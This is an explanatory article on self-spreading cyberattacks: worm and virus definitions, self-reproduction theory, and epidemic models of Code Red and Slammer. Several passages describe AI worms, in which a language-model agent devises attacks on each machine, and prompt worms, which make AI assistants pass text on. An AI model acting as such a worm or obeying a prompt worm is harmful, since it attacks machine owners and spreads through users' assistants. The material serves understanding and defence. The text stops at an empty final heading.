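# Self-spreading cyberattacks and automated vulnerability discovery by learning systems

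## What computer worms, vulnerabilities and attacking AI systems are

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. It enters each new machine by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The first worm to gain wide notice appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then connected a little over 60,000 computers, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), and the worm spread to thousands of them. Later worms did far more damage. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya cost its victims more than $10 billion.

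For most of this history, people wrote every part of a worm by hand. Learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules, have begun to change that. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine. One long-standing automated method of finding vulnerabilities, fuzzing, runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for failures.

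### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Security specialists define "vulnerability" more broadly than "bug". The *vulnerability* entry in the public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen definitions from official documents. Most cover weak procedures and controls as well as faulty code, though one counts only mistakes in software. *Vulnerability*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that handles reports of new flaws, lists software defects, configuration and design decisions, and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes.

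This broad definition matters because worms can exploit more than coding mistakes. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes the four ways in that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, gave his 1988 worm. A program that answered queries about a computer's users did not check the length of the text it received, so an overlong line could change what the program did. A mail program had a testing feature that accepted commands in place of an address, and many vendors and administrators had left it switched on. The worm also used lists of "trusted" machines, whose users could log in without a password, and it guessed passwords from lists of common words. Some sites told Spafford that this simple guessing quickly broke more than half of their passwords. The trust lists and the password check were both working as designed, so a definition that counts only coding mistakes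 would exclude half of the worm's ways in.

An exploit, such as the overlong line of text, is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Programmers at Berkeley had posted patches for the flaws that the 1988 worm used little more than a day after it appeared. But a patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it. Guan and colleagues point out that WannaCry and NotPetya used a vulnerability for which a patch had existed for months.

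A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people responsible for fixing it do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to prepare. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* calls a vulnerability an n-day once it is public. Disclosure does not change the flawed code, but defenders then know about the flaw and can take specific steps to stop attackers from using it.

### Worms and viruses

Worms and viruses both copy themselves, but writers distinguish them in different ways. Spafford defined a worm as a program that runs by itself and sends a fully working version of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts more weight on what users do. Viruses infect files that would not otherwise move, so they depend on user action and tend to spread more slowly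 than worms.

These tests can disagree. Melissa was code inside a Word document that travelled by e-mail, and it needed someone to open the document. That makes it a virus by Spafford's test, yet Weaver and colleagues discuss it among the e-mail worms and concede that the line between worms and viruses is "not all that sharp". Requiring a worm to spread without a person's help would exclude Melissa but still include the 1988 program.

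Researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory reported in 1982 on programs, which they called worms, that moved between machines to do useful work. Some people therefore wanted to call the 1988 program a virus, arguing that it was destructive and worms were not. Spafford objected that intent and effect are often hard to judge, and that it is better to name programs by how they spread.

A worm's payload is the part of its code that plays no role in spreading it. WannaCry's payload encrypted files. Code Red II, an earlier worm, left a back door that let anyone with a web browser give the machine commands. Weaver and colleagues found that by far the most common payload is none at all, or one that does not work. Their explanation is that a mistake in the spreading code usually stops a worm from spreading, while a worm with a mistake in its payload spreads just as well. A worm can do harm without a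 payload, as the 1988 worm did when it disabled computers by running too many copies of itself on them.

### One generation of a worm

Suppose a worm is running on an office computer, A. To spread, it has to find another machine, get into it, copy itself there and start the copy.

The simplest way to find a machine is to try network addresses, in order or at random, and see which ones answer. Another is to read the lists of other computers that A keeps for its own use, as the 1988 worm did. The internet was then so sparse that trying addresses would have found few machines. This step needs no vulnerability, because networked computers normally answer requests from other machines.

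If a second computer, B, answers, the worm sends its exploit. The exploit works only if B has the matching vulnerability. B then carries out instructions that it should have refused, and the worm gains access. If B's owner has installed the patch, the attempt fails and the worm goes on to the next address.

Copying is comparatively easy, since a program that can already give B commands can use B's ordinary functions for moving files. The 1988 worm first sent 99 lines of code, which the new machine compiled and ran. That small program then connected back to the infecting machine and fetched the rest of the worm.

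The copy must then start running. Often the vulnerability that let the worm in also lets it run the copy at once. Some worms can only write a file to B's disk and must wait until someone restarts the machine or logs in. Once the copy is running, B searches for more machines as A does, and the generation is complete.

Real worms sometimes merge these steps. Slammer, a 2003 worm, fitted into a single packet of data, so breaking in, copying and starting were practically one event. The vulnerability still had a separate role from the rest of the code. Without it, the receiving machine would have ignored the packet.

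### Language models and the agents built on them

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can process and produce text. During training, the model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts it when it makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Nobody writes out the rules it follows. Its output may be a poem, a computer program or a command, but the model cannot run the command by itself.

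A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They set the strength of the connections between the model's small processing units and so largely determine its output for a given input. They are stored data, and whoever copies them has copied the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which allows them to refuse requests or close an account. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and they have no such control over a copy on someone else's machine.

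The harness is the ordinary software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that the name comes from the harness that directs a horse's strength. Some writers prefer "scaffold", and *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now train leading models with particular harnesses, so the same model may perform quite differently in another one.

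A model and a harness make an agent when the harness runs the model in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website has stopped working. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model returns text containing a request for the server's log. The harness detects this request, reads the log and sends the contents back to the model along with the record so far. The next reply may request a settings file, and the one after that a change to it. The loop continues until a reply or a check indicates that the task is complete. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that without the loop, the system answers once and stops.

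The same arrangement can carry out an attack. A fixed worm is one whose author wrote all its ways of breaking in before releasing it. Every worm mentioned so far is fixed except the one that Guan and colleagues built, which is an AI worm. In an AI worm, a language model works out the attack on each target during the spread. A prompt worm is a text that makes AI assistants that read it pass it on to others. It can spread without any program moving between machines.

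### The attack and its maker

Descriptions of cyberattacks are full of words like "seeks", "targets" and "knows", which confuse three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the attack itself has a goal, meaning that something in it represents an outcome and chooses actions because they lead to that outcome. The second is whether the attack has a system model, meaning a representation of how the attacked system works that is used to predict what an input will do. (The term is unrelated to "language model", although a language model may contain a system model.) The third is whether the person who made the attack had a goal or a system model.

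Morris's goal in releasing the 1988 worm, as the Second Circuit described it, was to show the inadequacy of security on computer networks. He understood the systems well enough to discover their flaws and predict what his exploits would do. But the worm itself followed fixed rules and contained no representation of network security or of what its spread was supposed to prove.

Morris wanted the worm to stay unnoticed, so he had it check each machine for an existing copy. He worried that defenders would make their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine answered yes. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Copies piled up, and machines crashed across the country. Morris and a friend then sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until it was too late. By then Morris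 wanted the spread to stop, but that had no effect on what the program did.

The worm's password guessing complicates the answer about system models. To test a guess, the worm encrypted it and compared the result with the encrypted password stored on the machine. In effect, it predicted whether a login would succeed before attempting one. The routine it used, which Morris had included, reproduced one small piece of the attacked system. The worm had nothing comparable for the mail program or the trust lists, where it sent what Morris had prepared.

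The questions are even easier to confuse when the attacking program is an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent partly by its ability to make plans to achieve goals, so calling an attacking program an agent partly assumes that it has goals. The instruction in its harness may record the maker's goal, but we need evidence to determine whether the running system pursues that goal and how much it represents about its target.

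### Finding a flaw and spreading through it

Discovering a vulnerability and spreading through one are also separate tasks. Morris found the vulnerabilities himself before he released his worm, which only spread through them. Weaver and colleagues describe an even clearer case, the Slapper worm, whose writer took the source code of an earlier worm, Scalper, and inserted a new exploit. The code for scanning and copying did not depend on which flaw the worm used. Weaver and colleagues concluded that an attacker with such code ready could release a worm almost as soon as someone published a suitable vulnerability.

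Discovery here means finding a flaw that nobody has yet reported. Checking whether a particular machine has an already known flaw is vulnerability scanning, and CERT/CC distinguishes the two in its disclosure guidance. A worm can scan extensively without discovering anything. Guan and colleagues' worm identified weaknesses on each machine and devised its own attacks, but the weaknesses were common or had recently been described in public advisories. Fuzzing can find unknown flaws but has no means of copying itself. In principle, one system could both discover flaws and spread, and such a worm would not have to wait for a person to find its next way in.

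## How a program copies itself, and how a cell does

A worm can copy itself easily because the computers it enters already have functions for moving files. The mathematician John von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, described a design for a machine that could make another like itself without such help. Machine tools are usually more complicated than the things they make, but he concluded that machines above some minimum level of complication can reproduce themselves or even build something more complicated. Machines below that level can make only simpler ones.

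### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which loose parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. His machine consists of four things:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
- The copier, B, makes a duplicate of any description. Von Neumann compared it to a device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one.
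- The controller, C, makes the constructor and the copier act in the right order.
- The description, I, is a chain of parts whose arrangement encodes a machine, much as holes encode data on a tape.

Call A, B and C together D, and call the description of D I_D. The controller first has the constructor build what I_D describes, which produces a second D with an empty slot for a description. It then has the copier duplicate I_D and puts the duplicate in the slot. Finally, it releases the new machine:

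D + I_D → (D + I_D) and (D + I_D)

Von Neumann's description covers only D and the location of the slot, not the description itself. This avoids an infinite regress, in which a complete plan of a machine that contains its own plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on. The constructor follows the description as instructions to build D, while the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them and so produces the missing I_D. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, likewise explains that the machine must both copy and interpret the description because the description cannot describe itself. One description is enough for both uses. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, mention a version with two identical sets of instructions but see no logical need for the second.

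Each part has a counterpart in a cell. DNA is the description, and the enzymes that duplicate it before the cell divides are the copier. The constructor is the machinery that makes proteins, mainly the ribosomes, which follow RNA copies of genes. The controller is the hardest to locate because the timing of these events depends on many interacting molecules rather than on any single part. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier to the duplication of genetic material, five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

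The biologist Sydney Brenner said in an interview for Web of Stories that von Neumann had been right about the cell and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrong. Schrödinger thought that chromosomes contain both the plan of an organism and the means of carrying it out. In von Neumann's scheme, the description specifies the constructor but cannot build anything by itself, and the same is true of DNA.

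The comparison has limits. Von Neumann thought a gene probably contains only general cues, whereas his machine needs a complete description. A dividing cell also passes on working ribosomes and membranes, so its DNA never has to direct the building of a cell from loose parts.

### A program that prints itself

Software can use a description twice in the same way. This complete program, in the language Python, prints its own text:

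```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores, under the name s, a template for the whole program, with a gap, marked %r, where the stored text belongs. The second line fills the gap with the stored text, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (The \n stands for a line break, and the doubled percent sign prints as a single one.) The output matches the program exactly. The stored text serves both as the template that determines what the program prints and as the string of characters copied into the gap. Without the gap, the template would have to contain itself, and the regress would return.

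Programs in other languages can do this too. *Computer Viruses: The Abstract Theory Revisited* explains such programs through a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene proved that for any computation f(x, y) that a program can carry out, there is a program e that computes f(e, y) when given any input y. In effect, e can use its own text as if someone had supplied it. If f just returns x, then e prints itself. Other choices of f give programs that count their own characters or send their text elsewhere.

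The Python program reads no files and has no information about the computer it runs on. Its author wanted it to print itself and had to know Python, but the program has no goal, because nothing in it represents a copy as an outcome to achieve. A program can therefore copy itself without having a purpose or any information about the world outside it. Spreading requires more, because the printed text does nothing until someone runs it. A worm needs a way to put its copy on another machine and start it there.

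Most worms do not need Kleene's construction, because a program is already a string of symbols in a file and can serve as its own description. Von Neumann's machine was a three-dimensional object, so it needed a separate description. Webster and Malcolm, in *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, note that a computer virus can carry an encoded description of itself or obtain one by examining its own code.

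### Definitions of a computer virus

As a graduate student in 1983, Fred Cohen wrote a small self-reproducing program for a security seminar. His adviser, Leonard Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. Each later published a definition of the term.

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". Each infected program can infect others, so the virus can spread from user to user along any chain of sharing. Cohen thought people often misapplied the word to programs that only move through networks, such as the Xerox worm, because these do not infect other programs. By this definition, the 1988 worm was not a virus either.

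The definition does not mention harm. Cohen described a compression virus that asks the user's permission, shrinks a program file and attaches itself to the front so that it can expand the program whenever someone runs it. He estimated that it could save more than half the space programs occupy.

Cohen also defined a virus mathematically, as a sequence of symbols that causes a particular computing machine to write that sequence, or another from the same set, elsewhere in its memory. Whether a sequence is a virus therefore depends on the machine. Any finite sequence is a virus for some machine, because one can always design a machine that responds to it by copying it.

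Adleman (1988), in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a function, v, that turns any program p into an infected version, v(p). When an infected program runs, it does one of three things, depending on the data and programs present:

- It injures: it abandons p's task and does something else, which is the same whichever program v infected.
- It infects: it performs p's task but also replaces some other programs with their infected versions.
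- It imitates: it performs p's task and nothing more.

From these possibilities, Adleman derived four classes of virus: benign, Epeian, disseminating and malicious. Webster and Malcolm list them in *Formal Affordance-based Models of Computer Virus Reproduction*. Benign viruses only imitate. Epeian viruses, named after the builder of the Trojan Horse, injure but do not infect. Disseminating viruses infect but do not injure, and malicious ones do both. The definition is so broad that a tool that turned every program into a smaller one with identical behaviour would count as a benign virus, although it would never copy itself.

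Both men's definitions include more than most people would call a virus. A compiler translates programmers' code into a program that a computer can run, and developers often use a compiler to produce its own next version. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, accepted that such a compiler is a virus. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, objected that Cohen's mathematical version also covers editors and ordinary file-transfer programs, which can send copies of themselves when a user asks. In Spafford's view, these programs differ from viruses because their users know what they do, permit it and control the copying. The copying itself may still work in the same way.

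A chain letter, which asks each reader to send copies to others, is harder to classify. It changes no program, so it is not a virus by Cohen's verbal definition, and his mathematical definition would include it only if the reader counted as the machine. Yet both a chain letter and a prompt worm, whose readers are AI assistants, spread because of their content. Both are "replicators", a broader term for anything whose own features help bring about copies of it.

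Spafford himself raised the hard case of a photocopier's blueprint. People can follow the blueprint to build a photocopier, then use the machine to copy the blueprint. In von Neumann's terms, the blueprint is a description of a copier, and the people who follow it act as the constructor. Spafford thought it plainly wrong to say that the blueprint reproduces itself.

### Why no program can recognise every virus

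Cohen's 1984 paper also shows that perfect virus detection is impossible. Suppose a detector could correctly determine whether any program is a virus. Cohen describes a program, CV, that runs this detector on itself. If the detector classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing; otherwise, CV infects another program. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist. To run the detector on itself, CV needs its own text, which Kleene's theorem guarantees a program can have.

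A similar argument applies to disguised variants of a virus. It shows that no checker can always tell whether two versions do the same thing. Each version could run the checker on the pair. If the result was "equivalent", one version would print 1 and the other 0. If the result was "different", both would print nothing. The checker would be wrong in either case. Cohen argued that watching programs run does not solve the problem either, because a compiler acts as a virus only on certain inputs and a monitor would have to recognise those inputs in advance.

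The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, although another virus can evade that detector. Spafford observed that a program could find every infected file by calling all files infected. Real detectors must therefore balance missed viruses against false alarms, and the proof does not determine how good that balance can be. Other defences can still work despite the proof. A patch stops a worm that depends on the patched vulnerability, whether or not any program can recognise the worm.

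### Spafford's test for life

The resemblance between self-copying programs and cells led some researchers to ask whether computer viruses are alive. Spafford checked them against a published list of nine properties of life. He wrote about viruses but thought many of his comments also applied to worms.

| Property | Spafford's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time | Nearly met | A virus is a pattern of instructions, but it is doubtful whether it exists in space |
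| Self-reproduction | Apparently met, but questionable | Viruses multiply, but the computer does the copying |
| A stored description of itself | Met | The code is a template for new copies, much like DNA |
| Metabolism | Not met | The computer uses the energy |
| Interaction with its surroundings | Met | Viruses examine and alter the systems they run on |
| Parts that depend on one another | Met, with a difference | A virus fails without some of its parts but works again after reassembly |
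| Stability when conditions change | Met | Viruses can cope with disk errors, full storage and different systems |
| Ability to evolve | Not met | Programmers make the changes |
| Growth | Met | The number of infected systems was roughly doubling each year |

Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive and that nobody could make them so without drastically changing the definition of life. Much of his case is that a virus is a set of instructions that the computer carries out, just as people carry out the instructions in the photocopier's blueprint. He made a similar argument about metabolism, saying that the computer uses the energy and would use the same amount if it were running a game or nothing at all. Modern processors draw much less power when idle, but the computer still supplies and uses the energy.

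### How much a reproducer borrows

Webster and Malcolm replaced the question of whether something reproduces itself with the question of how much help it needs. They used the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", an action that one thing makes possible for another, as a cave affords an animal shelter. For each reproducer, they asked whether it supplies its own description and whether it supplies its own copying mechanism. The answers give four types, for which Webster and Malcolm offer these examples:

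| | Has its own mechanism | Borrows some or all of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Has its own description** | Type I: von Neumann's machine | Type II: a virus that infects bacteria |
| **Borrows some or all of the description** | Type III: a compiler | Type IV: a photocopied page |

A compiler can build another compiler only if someone gives it its own source code. Similarly, a file-transfer program may be one that sends itself only when a user selects its file. A page in a photocopier does even less, since the photocopier both scans it and prints the copy. A chain letter also depends on its reader to read and copy it, but it contains a request for copies that helps to obtain the reader's labour. Webster and Malcolm call a reproducer "active" if it helps to obtain what it lacks and "passive" if, like the page, it does not.

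Their analysis of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, divides the work of replication between virus and bacterium step by step. The virus attaches to a bacterium, sometimes with the help of receptors on the bacterium's surface. It then penetrates the cell and introduces its genetic material without help. The bacterium makes the components of new viruses and provides for their assembly. Both contribute to the last step, in which proteins that the bacterium made from the virus's genes break the bacterium open and release the new viruses. The virus is Type II because it brings a complete description of itself but relies on the bacterium for most of the mechanism.

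Biological viruses also fail parts of Spafford's test, because the host cell does most of their copying and they have no metabolism of their own. Nor do they meet his expectation that a living thing cannot recover after being taken apart. In 1955, biochemists separated the tobacco mosaic virus into protein and RNA, recombined them and obtained infectious virus again. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they don't deny on these grounds that viruses reproduce. Spafford was right that the computer does the copying, but this weakens only the comparison between computer viruses and cells, and it supports the comparison with biological viruses.

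Even a cell gets energy and materials from its surroundings, so dependence is a matter of degree. Webster and Malcolm cite a finding that viruses with large genomes depend less on their hosts than viruses with small ones. A large genome has room for genes that do work the host would otherwise do.

A difficulty with the classification, which Webster and Malcolm recognise, is that a reproducer's type depends on where one draws the boundary between it and its surroundings. They analysed a simple computer virus twice. When they counted only the file store as an outside helper, the virus was Type III, because it needed help only to find its own code. When they counted the operating system as a helper too, the virus was Type IV, like the photocopied page, because it also relied on the operating system's functions to write the copy.

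They conjectured that any reproducer could be classed as either Type I or Type IV, depending on where the boundary is drawn. For example, a bacteriophage and its host need no outside help if they are counted as one thing, but nothing reproduces unaided if the laws of nature count as a helper. Webster's *Formal Models of Reproduction* (2008) later developed this work into theorems about assisted and unassisted reproduction.

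Whether a virus copies itself therefore depends on where we draw the boundary, but the types are still useful when we have a reason to choose a particular one. Webster and Malcolm suggest choosing it based on what security software can observe. If the software can watch a virus's requests to the operating system, the operating system counts as an outside helper, and each action it performs for the virus gives the software a chance to detect the virus. Otherwise, the virus and the operating system are effectively one thing.

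### A worm that carries a language model's weights

If a worm carries the weights of an open-weight model and the harness that runs it, the infected computer uses the weights in two ways, as von Neumann's machine uses its description. It runs them to produce the next command of the attack and copies them to another machine as ordinary data. The model does not have to understand its weights or contain a representation of them, just as the Python program does not have to understand its stored text.

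If the infected computer counts as outside the worm, this worm is Type II. It carries a complete description but uses the computer's operating system, network connection and processor. The description includes the model, whose ten billion weights take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is at least five million times the typical length of a computer virus, which Spafford gave as 200 to 4,000 bytes.

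Another worm might carry only the harness and send its requests to a model on a company's server, so copying the worm would not copy the model. This worm is Type IV if the model counts as part of it, because its description is then incomplete, and Type II if the model counts as part of the surroundings, like the other resources the worm uses. Either way, the company can disable the copies by closing the accounts they use.

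A worm that carries its own model weights does not depend on a company's server, but each computer it infects must have enough storage for the model and enough memory and processing power to run it. In biological viruses, by contrast, a larger genome tends to mean less dependence on the host. Defenders can no longer stop every copy at one server, but the large transfers and heavy processor use give them more signs of infection to notice on each machine.

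## Whether computer infections grow and evolve like biological ones

Every copy of a worm can make more copies, so the number of infected machines can grow like cases of a contagious disease. Security researchers have therefore borrowed equations from epidemiology, which describe the early growth of some worms very accurately. Biological infections also evolve. Influenza viruses, for instance, change enough from year to year that an old vaccine may stop working. Ordinary worms do not evolve this way, mainly because computers copy them too accurately.

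### The growth of a worm that probes random addresses

Suppose a worm sends its exploit to addresses that it picks at random. Let Ω be the number of possible addresses, N the number of vulnerable machines, I the number infected so far, and s the number of addresses that each infected machine probes per second. A probe adds an infection only if it reaches a machine that is vulnerable and not yet infected, and the chance of that is (N − I)/Ω. The infected machines together send sI probes per second, so their number grows at the rate

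dI/dt = sI(N − I)/Ω

It is easier to follow the infected share of the vulnerable machines, a = I/N. Dividing both sides by N gives

da/dt = Ka(1 − a), where K = sN/Ω

K is the growth rate. It equals the probes each machine sends per second, multiplied by the vulnerable machines' share of all addresses. It is also the number of new infections that one infected machine causes per second at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. The solution is

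a = 1/(1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. The graph of this solution is S-shaped. At first a is tiny, 1 − a is practically one, and the infection grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/K seconds. Later the curve flattens, because more and more of the successful probes reach machines that already have the worm.

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) derived this equation to explain Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They assumed that all infected machines probe at the same rate, none recover, and nobody installs patches during the outbreak.

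Code Red's first version spread poorly because its copies all mistakenly started their random number generators from the same value, so they tried the same sequences of addresses. New copies mostly repeated the work of old ones, and the infection grew linearly. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and followed the S-shaped curve with K at about 1.8 per hour. It stopped itself at midnight and resumed on 1 August, when K was only about 0.7. The code had not changed, so the number of vulnerable machines must have fallen to a little under 40% of what it had been. Staniford and colleagues could estimate from the growth rate alone that owners had fixed more than half of the machines in between.

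The formula for K also explains why widely used software is attractive to worm writers. A larger N gives the worm more machines to infect and lets it find each one sooner.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) tracked it by recording the probes that arrived at blocks of internet addresses, including an otherwise unused network. They estimated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second), and counted 74,856 infected addresses.

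From these two numbers, the equation gives the rate at which each machine must have been probing. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that K was 0.69/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. Internet addresses were 32 bits long, so there were about 4.3 billion of them. With 75,000 vulnerable machines,

s = KΩ/N ≈ 4,700 probes per second

Moore and colleagues measured an average of about 4,000 scans per second from each infected machine. The uncertainty in the doubling time alone puts the calculated rate anywhere from 4,200 to 5,300. The count of machines is also a lower bound, because a fault in Slammer's random number generator meant the monitors missed some of them. The calculated and measured rates would agree if there were 88,000 vulnerable machines.

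One of their figures fits the equation less well. They equate the 8.5-second doubling time with seven new infections per machine per minute, apparently by dividing a minute by the doubling time. In the equation, newly infected machines start infecting others at once, so about five infections per machine per minute are enough to produce that doubling time.

Slammer spread so fast because it was small and did not wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and Moore and colleagues put its doubling time at 37 minutes. Slammer's 376 bytes fitted into one packet, which an infected machine could send to address after address as fast as its internet connection allowed. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 probes per second.

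The same speed soon limited the worm's growth. Starting from one machine, the equation predicts that Slammer would infect 90% of its targets in under three minutes, but it took up to ten. Moore and colleagues show in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the equation fits extremely well until the number of probes abruptly levels out. The worm had filled the links between networks, and some networks had failed. At their early rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million probes per second, but the total peaked at about 55 million because new copies had to share bandwidth with old ones and so added little to it.

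This flattening has a different cause from that of the S-shaped curve, which flattens when the worm runs out of machines to infect. It saved few machines, because at 55 million probes per second the average address still received a probe every 78 seconds. Many sites began to block Slammer's packets within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

### The reproduction number

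Infected machines do not usually stay infected forever. Suppose their owners clean them at a rate g but do not patch them, so that the worm can infect them again. The equation becomes

da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − ga

If infected machines are cleaned at a rate g, each stays infected for an average time of 1/g. Early in the outbreak, each infects others at a rate K, so it causes an average of K/g new infections before someone cleans it. This average is the reproduction number, R. If R is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If R is above one, the infection can grow until machines are infected as fast as they are cleaned. This happens when a share 1 − 1/R of the machines is infected, which is 80% if R is 5.

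*Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes simulations of 100 machines above and below the threshold at which a virus spreads as fast as users remove it. When the virus spread five times as fast as users removed it, the number of infections rose and then levelled off. When it spread 10% more slowly than users removed it, it infected a few machines but always disappeared. Even above the threshold, a virus may die out by chance while only a few machines are infected.

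Slammer spread too fast for owners to bring R below one by cleaning infected machines. Each infected machine initially caused another infection about every 12 seconds, so owners would have had to clean machines within 12 seconds, on average. Patching in advance also reduces R, by lowering N and therefore K, and Microsoft had released the patch six months before Slammer appeared. But if each infected machine stayed infected for an hour, R would have been about 290, and owners would have needed to patch more than 99.6% of the vulnerable machines beforehand.

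### Infections that spread slowly

Most computer viruses of the 1990s spread far more slowly than Slammer, if they spread at all. Researchers at IBM kept records of virus incidents among several hundred thousand office computers. White and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses ever appeared in these records, and that even the successful ones took months or years to become common.

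In *Measuring and Modeling Computer Virus Prevalence*, Kephart and White (1993) attributed the missing viruses partly to the threshold, because many could not spread as fast as people removed them. They argued that the others grew slowly because people exchanged software mostly within small groups, where a virus soon reaches machines that already have it. White and colleagues found that growth can then be roughly linear instead of exponential. Companies with good protection also had surprisingly few infected machines, perhaps because staff who found a virus on one machine checked nearby ones. Kephart and White called this a "kill signal".

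Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1997) point out in *Fighting Computer Viruses* that many viruses persisted for long periods on a small fraction of computers, which is hard to explain with the simple model. In that model, a virus can settle at 1% of machines only if R is about 1.01. A slightly lower R would eliminate it, and a moderately higher one would make it common. It is unlikely that many unrelated viruses would all have an R so close to one. Local sharing lowers the level at which a virus settles, but in Kephart and colleagues' simulations the reduction was too small to explain the observation.

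Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, offered an explanation based on unequal numbers of contacts. In a scale-free network, most machines have few connections but some have enormous numbers of them. These hubs are likely to catch an infection and can pass it to many others. In a large enough network of this kind, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold at all. An infection can persist however slowly it spreads, though it may affect very few machines. They calculated the infected share as approximately

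2e^(−1/(mλ))

where λ is the rate of infection across one connection divided by the rate of cure, and m is half the average number of connections. With an average of six connections and λ at 0.065, about 1% of machines are infected. If every machine had exactly six connections, the same virus would die out, because an infected machine would cause at most 0.39 new infections.

They also examined records of 814 real viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most disappeared quickly, but the survivors had characteristic lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, depending on the type of virus. Antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks of the first report, so a virus's survival depended much more on how quickly users protected themselves.

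Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed, without measuring it, that the network of e-mail contacts resembles the connections of the internet itself. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop later used data from a large computer installation to map the network that address books form (*Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, 2002). Its links have a direction, since one person may have another's address when the other doesn't have theirs.

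*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) shows more generally that the threshold of any given network depends on a single number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records its connections. If every machine has k contacts, this number is k. A single hub with 10,000 contacts raises it to at least 100. A finite network therefore has a threshold, but hubs can make it extremely low.

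Slammer probed random addresses, so every infected machine could reach every vulnerable one exposed to the internet, as the simple equation assumes. Viruses that travelled by diskette or e-mail spread through people's contacts, so their growth depended on how those contacts were connected.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

A software maker can send a patch to millions of machines at once, whereas vaccinating a population requires a separate dose for each person. Kephart and colleagues described an IBM prototype in which a central computer analysed a new virus, typically in under five minutes, and sent the cure back to the infected machine and its neighbours. They wrote that such a system could, in principle, immunise all the world's PCs very rapidly. But a patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and tens of thousands of owners had not installed the existing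 patch against Slammer.

Computers running the same software are far more alike than people are. People differ in their resistance to a disease, and some usually escape even a severe epidemic. Two machines running the same version of a program have the same flaws, so an exploit that works on one will normally work on the other. The closest biological parallel is a field of genetically identical crops. But a small difference in software can completely protect a machine from infection, though not always from harm. Staniford and colleagues report that Code Red II infected web servers running Windows 2000 but only crashed those running Windows NT.

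Defenders can also react to an infection they have only heard about. In early 1992, newspapers and television warned that on 6 March a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on perhaps millions of PCs. People queued to buy antivirus software. White and colleagues' records show a huge rise in reported infections in the two weeks before that date, because people were finding viruses already on their machines. They found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports then fell for several months, because the news about Michelangelo had raised the removal rate for all viruses. People change their behaviour during human epidemics too, but they have no equivalent of a program that finds and removes every known infection in minutes.

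Copies of a computer worm can also compete for bandwidth, as Slammer's did, whereas one person's cough does not make it harder for another to cough. An AI worm that carried its own model would reach this limit much sooner. Sending a 20-gigabyte model with ten billion weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 27 minutes. Slammer could in principle have sent more than 40 million copies of itself over the same connection in that time. Each infected machine's processing power would also limit how quickly the model could work out an attack. A worm that used a model on a company's server would avoid the transfer, but its growth would depend on how many requests the server accepted.

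### Variation, heredity and selection

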